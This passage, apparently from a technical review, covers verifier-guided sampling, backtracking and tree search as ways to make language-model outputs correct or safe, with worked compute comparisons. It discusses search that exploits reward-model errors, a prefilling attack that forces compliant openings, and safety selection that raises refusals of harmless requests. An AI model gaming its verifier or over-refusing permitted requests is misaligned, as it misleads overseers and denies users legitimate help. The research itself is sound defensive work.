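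### How strongly to trust the scores

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use an exponent α to control how strongly scores affect sampling. Their target gives each solution y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × V(y)^α,

where V(y) is the product of the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. At α = 0 the scores have no effect. At α = 1, with accurate estimates, the target is the base policy restricted to correct solutions. Larger values favour high scores more strongly than accurate probabilities would justify.

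A larger α also magnifies errors. Suppose a verifier overrates every step of a ten-step solution by 10%. At α = 1, the target makes that solution about 2.6 times (1.1^10) too likely compared with correctly scored solutions. At α = 10, the factor is about 14,000 (1.1^100).

The actual algorithm limits this by drawing at most five candidates at each step, so no step can become more than five times as likely as it is under the base policy. It accepts each candidate with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. It generates five solutions this way and returns the most common final answer.

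Fadeeva and colleagues tested it with a small mathematics model on five sets of reasoning problems. Average accuracy was 59.5% at α = 1, 63.1% at α = 10 and 62.5% at α = 20, so both stronger settings beat α = 1 even though stronger guidance leads to larger errors in theory. Weighted voting over 25 independent solutions reached 59.4% with about as many generated tokens as the best setting. Voting is harder to apply to safety, where free-form answers usually have no final answer to vote on.

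Beam search with the step-correctness score did much worse. It averaged 46.0% accuracy, below the 47.9% of a single sample, although it generated about 34 times as many tokens. It helped on MATH, which resembled the verifier's training data, but lowered accuracy on science questions from 56.0% to 44.8%. Beam search also became less accurate as the budget grew on two of the three problem sets used to test larger budgets. Both were outside the verifier's training domain.

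The kind of partial score also mattered. Beam search averaged 58.7% when it scored steps by the estimated chance of reaching the right answer instead of by their correctness. A step that restates the problem is correct but makes no progress, so a search guided only by correctness can keep choosing such steps. Similarly, a safety check applied only to the latest step can miss a harmful plan that begins with a harmless step.

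### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

As with whole outputs, wrongly accepting a step is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one if the system can redraw rejected steps. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong acceptance a *soundness* error and a wrong rejection a *completeness* error. Soundness errors do extra harm in a step-by-step system because later steps build on the bad one.

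In the ten-step example, suppose a stricter check accepts only half of the safe steps (tau = 0.5) but lowers f from 5% to 1%. The share of fully safe outputs rises from 88% to 95%, and the number of step generations rises from 13 to 25. If tau fell to 0.5 but f stayed at 5%, the share would fall to 78%, because a larger fraction of the accepted steps would be unsafe.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a learned verifier can turn a weak generator into a reliable one by filtering its candidate steps. If each next step is correct with probability α (unrelated to the exponent above), the generator alone may complete L correct steps with a probability of only α^L. With the verifier, the rate of wrong outputs depends mainly on soundness errors, while completeness errors lead mainly to abstentions. The guarantee assumes that the class of verifiers being learned contains a perfect one, and that every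 correct beginning has a sufficiently likely correct next step.

Forbidding wrong acceptances can make learning much harder. With 1,024 candidate verifiers, a learner that may wrongly accept or wrongly reject steps makes at most about ten mistakes before finding a perfect verifier. A learner that must never accept a wrong step makes 1,023 mistakes in the worst case. For the class of verifiers that produces this worst case, a learner allowed a single wrong acceptance makes at most one mistake in total.

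The training data matter too, because a verifier's decisions change which partial outputs it evaluates next. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where one wrong rejection leads the generator to a hidden error that ordinary training data almost never contain. Training the verifier on partial outputs from its own interaction with the generator avoids this problem. For tree search, collecting training examples from the search itself is therefore safer than using only complete outputs of the base policy.

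Wrong rejections do more harm in beam search because the search cannot return to a branch it has dropped. Most of the failures Yu, Li and Wang found were of this kind. A threshold that works well when the system can resample a step may therefore be too strict for beam search.

### Going back to an earlier step

Backtracking lets a system undo steps it has already accepted. Suppose the check in the ten-step example is perfect but detects each unsafe step only after the system has generated the next one. If the system can then erase both steps and try again, it must generate about 15 steps to produce a fully safe output, compared with 12.5 when the check is immediate.

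Botta and colleagues tested a simple form of backtracking. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the system erases the last B tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable tokens and continues sampling. It can do this at most Q times. It uses the most probable tokens because unusual beginnings tend to lead the model into mistakes.

They trained a small model to write balanced brackets and collected beginnings where it had gone wrong. Continuing from these beginnings in the ordinary way succeeded 33% of the time. Erasing more tokens before continuing raised the success rate:

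| Tokens erased | Successful completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 79% |

In that test, the experimenters chose where to backtrack. A single-layer verifier trained on 792 labelled strings was then used to choose instead. With up to four corrections of six tokens each, this method reached 92% on the same kind of beginnings. On 10,000 new unusual beginnings, where the model made far fewer errors without backtracking, backtracking reduced errors from 240 to 179.

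The gain was smaller when CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases for a Python function. With backtracking, the number of distinct correct test cases was 71% of the number requested, compared with 66% for the best ordinary sampling settings. Replacing the verifier's verdicts with random ones also gave 66%, so the gain came from backtracking at the right times. It also helped to save the limited backtracking quota for clear errors, by backtracking only when the verifier gave the text less than a 10% chance of being correct, rather than less than 50%.

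### The VGB random walk

Rohatgi and colleagues developed VGB, a form of backtracking that can reach the correct distribution even when the partial scores are wrong. From a partial output y_1…y_h, VGB can add any next step or erase the last one. It chooses among these moves at random, in proportion to the following weights:

- for adding y_(h+1), the weight is π_ref(y_(h+1) | y_1…y_h) × V(y_1…y_(h+1));
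- for erasing y_h, the weight is V(y_1…y_h).

The search can only add a step at the start and can only erase one at a finished output. The version in the proofs also stays in place half the time.

Suppose a partial output has a score of 0.4 and two equally likely next steps, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The weights for adding them are 0.3 and 0.05, and the weight for erasing is 0.4. VGB therefore goes back with probability 0.4/0.75, or 53%. It is more likely to go back when every continuation scores low, so it can use later information to correct an earlier choice.

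The final distribution is right because each connection in the tree has the same weight in both directions. If every weight at a node is multiplied by the base policy's probability of reaching that node, the connection between a beginning and its extension y_1…y_h has weight

π_ref(y_1…y_h) × V(y_1…y_h),

whichever end the walk is at. In the long run, such a walk visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished output has only one connection, so VGB visits it in proportion to π_ref(y) × V(y). If the scores of finished outputs are exact, this is the target distribution. Errors in the partial scores affect how long the walk takes, but not the relative probabilities of the finished outputs.

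With exact partial scores, the weights for adding a step sum to the weight for erasing one, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. Such a walk needs about H² moves to first reach depth H. In the ten-step example, VGB makes 100 moves and generates about 69 steps, including rejected proposals. Step-by-step rejection generates 12.5 steps, and finishing every output takes 93. For 20-step outputs, the figures are about 260 for VGB, 25 for step-by-step rejection and 1,735 for finishing every output. VGB is therefore a poor choice if the partial scores are known to be accurate, but it can still take far less computation than drawing long outputs from scratch.

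The formal guarantee requires every partial score to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. A run then takes on the order of

H² × (1 + ε)^4 × ln(1/δ)

moves to come within distance δ of the target, apart from logarithmic factors. Scores that are wrong by up to a factor of 2 can thus multiply the time by 16. A run can also end at an unfinished output, and the chance of ending at a finished one may be only about 1/H. Repeating runs until one finishes raises the total to the order of H³ moves. Making the walk wait longer at finished outputs brings it back to H². At 400 single-token steps, H² is 160,000, so dividing the output into longer steps can save a great deal.

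### Which errors backtracking can handle

The guarantee requires exact scores for finished outputs, which a safety system does not have. Suppose VGB uses the whole-output filter from the ten-step example, which accepts 95% of safe outputs and 5% of unsafe ones. VGB then approaches the same distribution as rejection sampling with that filter, in which 70% of outputs are safe. It may reach that distribution with less computation, but more moves cannot raise the share of safe outputs in it. In this example, plain step-by-step checks with the same error rates return a safe output more often.

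Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not require exact final scores or a bound on every partial score. At each depth, the ratio of estimated to true value, averaged over beginnings drawn from the target distribution, must be at most 1 + ε. The same must hold for the inverse ratio. VGB then gives most target outputs a probability that isn't too far below the correct one. Specifically, outputs that make up a share 1 − δ of the target each keep at least

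δ / (48 × H × (1 + ε)²)

of their target probability. For H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is only about 1/5,800, and the bound on the number of moves grows as H^5. This guarantee is mainly useful for ensuring that good outputs appear at all, after which best-of-N can choose among them.

Three other measures of accuracy are insufficient for any efficient algorithm to have a useful guarantee:

- a small average ratio error on the base policy's own outputs;
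- a small absolute error in the estimated value;
- a small mean squared error in the logarithm of the value.

Average error can be low even when the estimates fail completely on rare good outputs, because those outputs contribute little to the average. Absolute error can be misleading when true values are tiny. If each step of a 50-step output is safe with probability 0.8, the true value at the start is about 0.000014, so an estimate of 0.01 has a small absolute error but is about 700 times too high. Ordinary value training minimises squared error on the base policy's outputs, so a low training loss does not guarantee the accuracy that VGB needs.

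Later work extends VGB but keeps some of these requirements. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts it to models that can fill in text in any order, and assumes exact scores for finished outputs and the same limit on the ratio error. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to continuous outputs and analyses the bias caused by omitting a correction to the backtracking weights. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader family of random walks that can return to earlier states.

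The experiments by Rohatgi and colleagues support the theory on small tasks. On the three-letter example with trained value models, VGB stayed closer to the target than step-by-step sampling did, and its advantage grew with length. It also found acceptable outputs faster in another synthetic task, where many scores carried little information until a later step. On bracket completion, it combined accuracy and variety better than methods that choose among blocks of text, while calling the base model about as often.

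When a small language model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with an average error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods matched the types of test case about equally well. To save time, the experiments stopped each walk at its first finished output, which can bias the results and is not covered by the formal guarantee. Even with this shortcut, most of the improvements took extra computation.

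## Computation measured when the goal is safety

Only a few experiments have compared tree search with best-of-N on safety tasks, and their results differ on which method needs less computation. Some measure computation in FLOPs, others in seconds or generated reasoning steps. Wei and colleagues call for a standard way of reporting compute to make such comparisons possible.

### What each method uses

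The approximation of two operations per parameter and token applies to the verifier as well as the generator. If they have P_v and P_g parameters,

FLOPs ≈ 2 × P_g × (tokens the generator processes) + 2 × P_v × (tokens the verifier reads).

The verifier's share can grow quickly in a tree search, because each call may make it reread all the earlier text.

*Caching* avoids the rereading by storing the intermediate results that a language model computes for each token. The model then processes only the new tokens when the text grows, and outputs with the same beginning can share one stored copy of those results. Two 32-token outputs that share their first 24 tokens need storage for 40 tokens instead of 64.

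Suppose the prompt has L tokens and a finished answer has T tokens. Beam search keeps w partial outputs and tries K extensions of each, in steps of s tokens. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) runs R rounds. Each round adds a step, looks ahead ℓ tokens and scores the result once.

| Method | Tokens generated | Verifier calls | Tokens read, no cache | Tokens read, full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N × T | N | N × (L + T) | L + N × T |
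| Beam search | w × K × T | w × K × T/s | w × K × (T/s) × (L + (T + s)/2) | L + w × K × T |
| MCTS | R × (s + ℓ) | R | R × (L + average length scored) | L + R × (s + ℓ) |

If each step is a single token, beam search generates only w × T tokens, because one pass of the generator gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The verifier still has to score each candidate.

The table compares best-of-32 with a token-by-token beam search that keeps eight partial outputs and tries four next tokens for each. Both methods use a generator with 8 billion parameters and a filter with 1 billion, with a 100-token prompt and a 32-token answer. The generator processes the prompt once in both cases.

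| | Best-of-32 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the generator processes | 1,124 | 356 |
| Filter calls | 32 | 1,024 |
| Tokens the filter reads, no cache | 4,224 | 119,296 |
| Tokens the filter reads, full cache | 1,124 | 1,124 |
| Total TFLOP, no filter cache | 26 | 244 |
| Total TFLOP, full filter cache | 20 | 8 |

Beam search uses nine times as much computation as best-of-32 if the filter rereads everything, and less than half as much if it rereads nothing. For a 400-token answer, the ratio grows to about 32 with full rereading but hardly changes without rereading.

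A filter can't fully use the cache if its instructions come after the answer, because it has to process them again at every call. If the instructions are 50 tokens long, this adds 3 TFLOP to best-of-32 and 102 TFLOP to beam search, so beam search again takes more computation.

### Tree search against an attack

Qiu and colleagues measured computation in TFLOP, using Llama 3 8B to generate answers and Llama Guard 3 1B to score them for safety. The attack forces the answer to begin as if the model were complying. The researchers fixed the first ten tokens this way, excluded them from the safety check, and let the model write at most 32 more.

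The first comparison used a tenth of Harmful HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests. At about 90 TFLOP per prompt, roughly 50% of attacks still succeeded against best-of-N, 70% against REBASE and 80% against MCTS. The researchers then varied how widely two of the searches explored:

| Search | Setting | TFLOP | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2 children per node | 122 | 78.1% |
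| Beam search | 4 children per node | 320 | 56.2% |
| MCTS | No lookahead | 81 | 90.6% |
| MCTS | Lookahead of 2 steps | 87 | 87.5% |

Doubling the number of children in beam search made it safer but used 2.6 times as much computation. By the formula above, this change alone can at most double the computation, so another setting, such as the beam width, probably changed too.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that more exploration makes search less efficient. They define efficiency as

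ln(F_max / F) / (attack success rate),

where F is the computation used and F_max is an upper limit that they chose. For beam search they set F_max to 500 TFLOP, which gives a score of 1.80 with two children and 0.80 with four. With any limit above about 3,800 TFLOP, four children would score higher. For MCTS they set the limit to 100. With the limit of 500 that they used for beam search, the two MCTS settings would have almost identical scores, 2.01 and 2.00. The conclusion therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

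The sample was also very small, probably 32 prompts, since all four success rates in the table are multiples of 1/32. If so, the two MCTS settings differ by one prompt and the two beam searches by seven. At 90 TFLOP, best-of-N stopped only about six more attacks than REBASE.

A larger test supports the ranking. Qiu and colleagues gave every method about as much computation as best-of-32 uses. They tested the methods on all of Harmful HEx-PHI (the published rates are consistent with 330 prompts) and on 200 dangerous or offensive prompts from a second collection, Ai2 Refusals. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against each method, including their own, SAFFRON-1.

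| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| MCTS | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| REBASE | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The 17.6-percentage-point gap between best-of-N and REBASE on Harmful HEx-PHI is nearly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between REBASE and MCTS is too small to distinguish from chance on either collection.

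### Scoring every next token in one call

SAFFRON-1 is a form of beam search that needs far fewer verifier calls. An ordinary process reward model R needs one call for each possible next token. Qiu and colleagues replace it with a *multifurcation reward model* M, which takes the text so far and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary in a single call. The score for token a estimates the score R would give the text with a added.

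To train M fully, they would have had to run R on many possible next tokens at every position. They used only the token that actually came next in existing conversations. If s is the text so far and a is that token, training minimises

(M(s)_a − R(s followed by a))².

The conversations came from a public Anthropic data set of human preferences, and Llama Guard 3 1B provided 4 million token-level scores. To build M, the researchers started from Llama Guard and trained a small number of added parameters and one adjustable offset per vocabulary token in the final layer. On a scale from about −10 to +10, most of M's scores were within 1 point of Llama Guard's.

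Training never adjusts the offsets of tokens that don't appear in the training text, so their scores may be arbitrary. SAFFRON-1 gives these tokens a score of minus infinity, which rules them out.

At each step, the search does the following:

1. For each of the N partial outputs in the beam, find the most probable next tokens that together reach a probability of 0.8.
2. Call M once per partial output to score all of those tokens.
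3. Keep the N extensions with the highest scores.

The first step keeps the text fluent, since choosing tokens by safety score alone might select one that makes no sense. On Harmful HEx-PHI, the attack success rate fell from 82.7% with a beam of one to 55.8% with a beam of eight and 33.6% with a beam of 64.

Qiu and colleagues also used a cache that stores the shared beginnings of outputs only once, and they gave best-of-N the same cache. SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to about 40%, while best-of-N needed about 190. This threefold difference is only a rough estimate because it comes from the small subset, where one prompt changes the attack success rate by 3 percentage points.

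The SAFFRON-1 paper does not report giving REBASE and MCTS the same cache as SAFFRON-1. In the worked example, a one-call reward model would reduce the total for beam search from 244 to about 65 TFLOP without a filter cache, but only from 8 to about 6 TFLOP with a full cache. Some of SAFFRON-1's advantage over the other searches could therefore come from caching.

The method works only if the reward model and the base policy use the same tokenizer. It also can't protect a model whose parameters are public, because an attacker can run the model without the search.

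### What the SAFFRON-1 results leave open

Llama Guard 3 1B provided the scores that guided every method, and Qiu and colleagues don't name a separate judge of whether an attack succeeded. If Llama Guard was also the judge, the results measure how much computation it takes to find outputs that Llama Guard rates as safe. A harmful answer that it wrongly rated as safe would count as a success for the defence. SAFFRON-1 uses an estimate of Llama Guard's score to choose every token, so it has more opportunities than best-of-N to find such answers. When Wachi and colleagues judged outputs with a second classifier, drawing more samples sometimes increased the share of unsafe outputs.

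Using the same model for both roles would also explain why best-of-N made slow progress. Best-of-32 would then fail only if the filter rejected all 32 answers, which happened on 58% of the Harmful HEx-PHI prompts. Without a defence, about 10% of answers passed. If every prompt had a 10% chance, all 32 draws would fail only 3% of the time. On most of the prompts where best-of-32 failed, the model must therefore almost never have written an answer that the filter would accept. Drawing additional complete answers helps little on these prompts, but choosing safer tokens during generation can make an acceptable answer much more likely.

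The 32-token limit makes the safety results harder to interpret. The limit allows about two sentences, so an answer might pass because it was cut off before the harmful part. A model might also begin to refuse within the limit and then go on to answer the harmful request.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary tree search partly to safety prompts being open-ended, which rules out voting on a final answer. This doesn't explain why best-of-N did better, because it doesn't vote either. SAFFRON-1 also works without voting. Ordinary beam search often lost to independent sampling in mathematics too, so the problem is not specific to safety. The number of verifier calls and the computation each one takes are a better explanation. *Efficient Inference Scaling for Safety Assurance*, the NeurIPS version of the paper, gives this explanation in its abstract.

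The evidence on usefulness consists of selected examples. In some, SAFFRON-1 declined a request about self-harm and suggested sources of support. A model trained to resist the same attack gave more repetitive answers, and 77% of them contained the same opening refusal right after the forced words. Qiu and colleagues did not score helpfulness and tested only harmful prompts.

### A search that beat best-of-N

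*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports a large advantage for search. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget of 10 and subtracts a learned cost as the text grows. A partial answer that has used up its budget gets a very large penalty, and the search ranks the others by reward.

InferenceGuard extends answers in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens in total. For each block, it generates N continuations and keeps the best quarter. If none is within budget, it tries once more, without reusing any failed continuation's token at the same position. An optional *critic*, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, uses the generator's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget and what its reward will be.

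The experiments tested 7-billion-parameter models on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety data set. The table shows the results for Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training. Best-of-N and beam search also used the budget rule here.

| Method | Answers within budget | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-200 | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 |
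| Best-of-500 | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Beam search, N = 128 | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 |
| Beam search, N = 256 | 61.8% | 8.69 | 82 |
| InferenceGuard, N = 128 | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic, N = 128 | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |

InferenceGuard kept far more answers within the safety budget than best-of-500 did, in less than half the time. Ordinary beam search was only about as safe as best-of-200, but it took two-thirds as long and its answers received higher rewards.

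Under the budget rule, best-of-N returns an answer within budget whenever it has drawn one, so all 500 draws must have gone over budget on about a third of the prompts. InferenceGuard succeeded on many of these prompts by banning the tokens of failed continuations, which forces the model to generate less probable text. This may also make the text worse. Average reward was lower than with beam search, and one of the refusals that Ji and colleagues print is barely grammatical.

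The differences were much smaller for Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training. In about 40 seconds, best-of-100 kept 97.2% of answers within budget, beam search 97.4% and InferenceGuard 99.7%, or 100% with the critic. Both searches had an average reward above 10, compared with 8.55 for best-of-100. With this model, search mainly produced higher-scoring answers in the same time, with nearly the same safety.

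The InferenceGuard experiments, like those for SAFFRON-1, used the same model to guide the search and evaluate the result. The cost model's scores determined the remaining budget during the search and then which answers counted as safe. A single reward model also served both purposes. Ji and colleagues report that the highest cumulative costs under InferenceGuard were just below the budget. Staying this close to the budget maximises reward but leaves little room for error in the cost model.

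The "almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem that an exactly optimal policy stays within budget with probability 1, provided that some policy has finite penalised cost. A search with 128 candidates only approximates the optimal policy, which is why 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget. The theorem also assumes that the learned cost measures harm correctly. Ji and colleagues leave testing against attacks to future work.

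### Equal numbers of steps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, used a separate judge and found that search and best-of-N performed about equally. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about risks step by step before answering. During training, MCTS explored different lines of reasoning, and the model rated its own final answers for safety S and helpfulness H, each from −1 to 1. The reward was

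S × H + 2S.

Every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one. Greater helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. In the fireworks example, the kit answer (S = 1, H = 0.8) gets a reward of 2.8, a bare refusal (S = 1, H = −1) gets 1, and the disguised plan (S = −1, H = 0.8) gets −2.8. If the model misclassified the disguised plan as safe, the plan would get 2.8, the same as the kit answer.

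The researchers then trained a process reward model on about 70,000 pairs of answers, both partial and complete, from the search trees. They used it for best-of-N and beam search, and compared the two methods at equal numbers of generated reasoning steps. For example, best-of-eight counted the same as a beam search that kept two partial answers and tried four extensions of each.

GPT-4o, which had not guided the search, graded the answers on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests under two kinds of attack. Both methods raised the average score by about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is best. Beam search raised it from 0.88 to 0.94, which halved the gap to a perfect score. The extra computation also improved answers to ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, both methods raised the win rate against GPT-4 by more than 3 percentage points from 38.7%.

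Counting steps leaves out the computation used by the reward model, which was as large as the generator. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and each answer has four steps of 100 tokens. Both methods generate 3,200 tokens. Without a cache, the reward model processes 4,000 tokens for best-of-eight and 11,200 for beam search, so beam search uses about twice as much computation in total. With a full cache, the two use the same amount. Methods that tie at equal steps therefore also tie at equal computation only if the system caches well.

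### Guiding a single path token by token

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compared best-of-N with methods that guide a single output as the model generates it, instead of searching a tree. These methods add a weighted reward to the log probability of each possible next token, so the model tends to choose tokens with higher rewards. Both these methods and the paper's version of best-of-N used helpfulness minus weighted harm as the reward.

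Best-of-N did best when learned models scored the answers. By the same scores, all three guided methods were less helpful than the base policy, though less harmful. The study did not give the methods equal computation, so it doesn't show which one needs the least computation to reach a given level of safety.

How the researchers trained the partial scores seems to explain much of the difference between the guided methods. One method applied a reward model trained on complete answers to partial ones. Another trained on partial answers but gave each the same label as the full answer. The strongest, CD-Q, estimated the future reward from each partial answer, much like the value function described earlier. Chittepu and colleagues built their version of CD-Q to score all next tokens in one pass, as SAFFRON-1 does, but best-of-N still had the better balance when learned models were used to score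 the answers. Partial scores that take little compute are therefore not enough to make token-by-token guidance better than best-of-N.

### Refusing harmless requests

None of these experiments counted how often selection makes a system refuse harmless requests. Researchers designed XSTest to detect exaggerated caution, but Zhang and colleagues used only its harmful prompts, where refusal was the desired answer. Their AlpacaEval result is indirect evidence against widespread over-refusal, since refusing ordinary requests would have lowered the win rate. But it provides little evidence about refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the fireworks prompt.

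Selecting for safety alone could make over-refusal much worse. Suppose the base policy refuses a harmless request 5% of the time and the filter scores a refusal slightly higher than a useful answer. Best-of-32 then returns a refusal whenever at least one of its 32 samples is a refusal, which happens 81% of the time. A system that returns the first answer above a threshold would still refuse only 5% of the time if useful answers also pass. More computation therefore increases refusals only if the system keeps searching for a higher safety score after finding an acceptable answer.

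Ji and colleagues measured an extreme version of this problem. They used only the learned cost to guide ARGS, a token-by-token method that Chittepu and colleagues also tested. With Beaver-7B-v3, 98.4% of answers stayed within budget, but the average reward fell to 0.01, from 5.83 for a single ordinary answer. Many answers were too short to be useful, and the printed examples are mostly incoherent.

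SAFFRON-1 also ranks partial outputs by safety alone, but its limit on candidate tokens offers some protection against favouring refusals. If likelier openings account for 80% of the probability, the search excludes the opening of a refusal. When the model is about equally likely to answer or refuse, both openings become candidates, and the search favours the refusal if the filter scores it even slightly higher. A reward like the one in STAIR avoids this by scoring a safe and helpful answer above a refusal, provided the model rates the answer as safe.

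## Dividing a fixed budget between generating and checking

A developer with a fixed amount of computation per request can draw more samples, check each one more carefully, or replace independent samples with a search. A stricter threshold adds no computation per sample, but more samples fail, so the developer needs to draw more of them to find one that passes. The best choice depends on quantities the developer can measure beforehand on labelled outputs.

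| Use of the budget | Quantity to measure | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| More samples, any accepted one returned | p, tau and f | Safe outputs are rare, and f/tau is much smaller than p/(1 − p) |
| More samples, highest score returned | The top scores of safe and unsafe outputs | Safe outputs still win at the very top |
| More checks per output | tau and f for several checks combined | f falls relative to tau |
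| A more accurate filter or reward model | f/tau, or the error ε | Most failures are unsafe outputs that passed |
| A stricter threshold | tau and f at both settings | f falls by a larger factor than tau |
| A second generator | Its p on prompts where the first one fails | It does better than the first one there |
| Search in place of independent samples | tau and f on unfinished outputs | The verifier recognises unsafe steps early |

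Before dividing the budget, it helps to count how many of the current system's failures occur because no safe response was generated, and how many occur because the reward model scored an unsafe response above a safe one. In the filter test by Wachi and colleagues with the Beaver reward model, a safe response was available in most of the cases where an unsafe one was selected, so generating more samples could have prevented few of those failures.

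A second generator adds little if it fails on the same prompts as the first. Suppose each of two models always answers half of all prompts safely and never the other half. One draw from each covers all prompts if they fail on opposite halves, but only 50% if they fail on the same half, which is no better than two draws from one model. Real models seem closer to failing on the same half. On 128 competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, and 38 problems that both solved less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

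### Rules of thumb

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, looked for a general rule for dividing computation between solutions and checks. They had a model write S solutions to a problem and then write out V separate checks of each one. The solution with the best average verdict won. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the computation is proportional to

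S × (1 + λV).

In their main tests λ was 2, so eight solutions with four checks each took as much computation as 72 unchecked solutions.

Running 32 written checks on each solution matched majority voting's accuracy on the MATH problems with a quarter as many solutions. Including the checks, however, this method needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. For developers who do use written checks, a fitted rule for larger budgets has the best number of solutions growing as the 0.57th power of computation and the best number of checks per solution as the 0.39th power. A tenfold budget therefore means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

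These ratios may not apply to safety. Voting is rarely possible there, and many filters output only a score, which leaves more of the budget for generating samples.

An older rule is to choose the method by the difficulty of the prompt. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted 500 MATH problems into five levels by how often a PaLM 2 model solved them. They picked the best method for each level using half of the problems and tested those choices on the other half. Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets and on fairly hard problems. On easy problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, which they attributed to the search exploiting errors in the process reward model. Neither method helped much on the hardest level. Choosing the method by level nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation,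 such as 16 generations instead of 64.

That saving leaves out the computation for estimating difficulty. Snell and colleagues used 2,048 samples per problem, 128 times the 16 generations they then allocated. But they found that the verifier's average score could replace the true solve rate with little loss, so a developer doesn't need labels for every prompt. This shortcut could fail on an attacked prompt, because disguised plans that fool the filter also raise the average score, so the prompt would look easy.

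Later studies found no general rule. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best method depends heavily on the generator, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems and found that none was best throughout.

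### Planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar proposes measuring instead of relying on a rule. The method, called SPLIT, has four steps:

1. Run a pilot. Draw 8 to 64 outputs for each of a set of tasks, label each output right or wrong, and record the verifier's verdicts.
2. Estimate how p varies between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and the verifier's tau and f.
3. List the possible configurations. For each one, work out how many samples the budget allows and predict the success rate, using the formula for S_N averaged over the estimated range of tasks.
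4. Use the configuration with the highest prediction.

A configuration specifies the generators, the mix between them, and either the number of judge calls per sample or the threshold. If each sample and each judge call uses one unit of the budget, 16 units allow eight samples with one call each, four samples with three calls each, or one sample with fifteen calls.

The estimates in step 2 correct for the small number of pilot samples. A task with no right answers among 32 samples could still have a p of 1% or 2%. SPLIT therefore fits a Beta(α, β) distribution to the values of p across tasks. The estimate for a task with k right answers out of n is then

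(α + k) / (α + β + n).

With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, a task with no right answers out of 32 gets an estimate of 1.5% instead of zero.

Iyengar tested SPLIT with public data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, covering 26 models, and used half of the tasks in each benchmark for calibration and the other half for testing. In every setting, a version of SPLIT fell only 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The table gives the smallest and largest losses in the main tests. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

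| Rule | Smallest loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, best version for each setting | 0.02 (GPQA) | 0.82 (CodeContests) |
| Always use the strongest model | 0.94 (CodeContests) | 12.72 (MATH) |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 (MATH-500) | 11.95 (MATH) |
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 (MATH-500) | 2.58 (GPQA) |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 (MATH-500) | 3.84 (GPQA) |

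The two losses of about 12 points make those rules look weaker than they are. A sample from the strongest model used about as much of the budget as eight samples from a smaller one, so the smallest budgets didn't cover a single sample under either rule, and both scored zero. A developer would not follow the rules at budgets that small. At large budgets they were close to the best allocation.

SPLIT's performance also depends on which version is used. On software-engineering tasks, a version that assumed the verifier's error rates were the same for every task lost 2.36 points, while one that allowed them to vary by task lost 0.33. Choosing between the two automatically lost 0.56 points.

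Inaccurate predictions can still lead to a good choice of configuration, because an error that affects every configuration equally doesn't change their order. On MATH, the largest prediction error averaged 11 points, but the chosen configuration lost only 0.54. Predictions were weakest for systems that return the highest-scoring output, as best-of-N does. On the software tasks, SPLIT's average error for such a system was 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple curve fitted to the pilot. The prediction was very sensitive to the top scores. Replacing their measured distribution with a normal one turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

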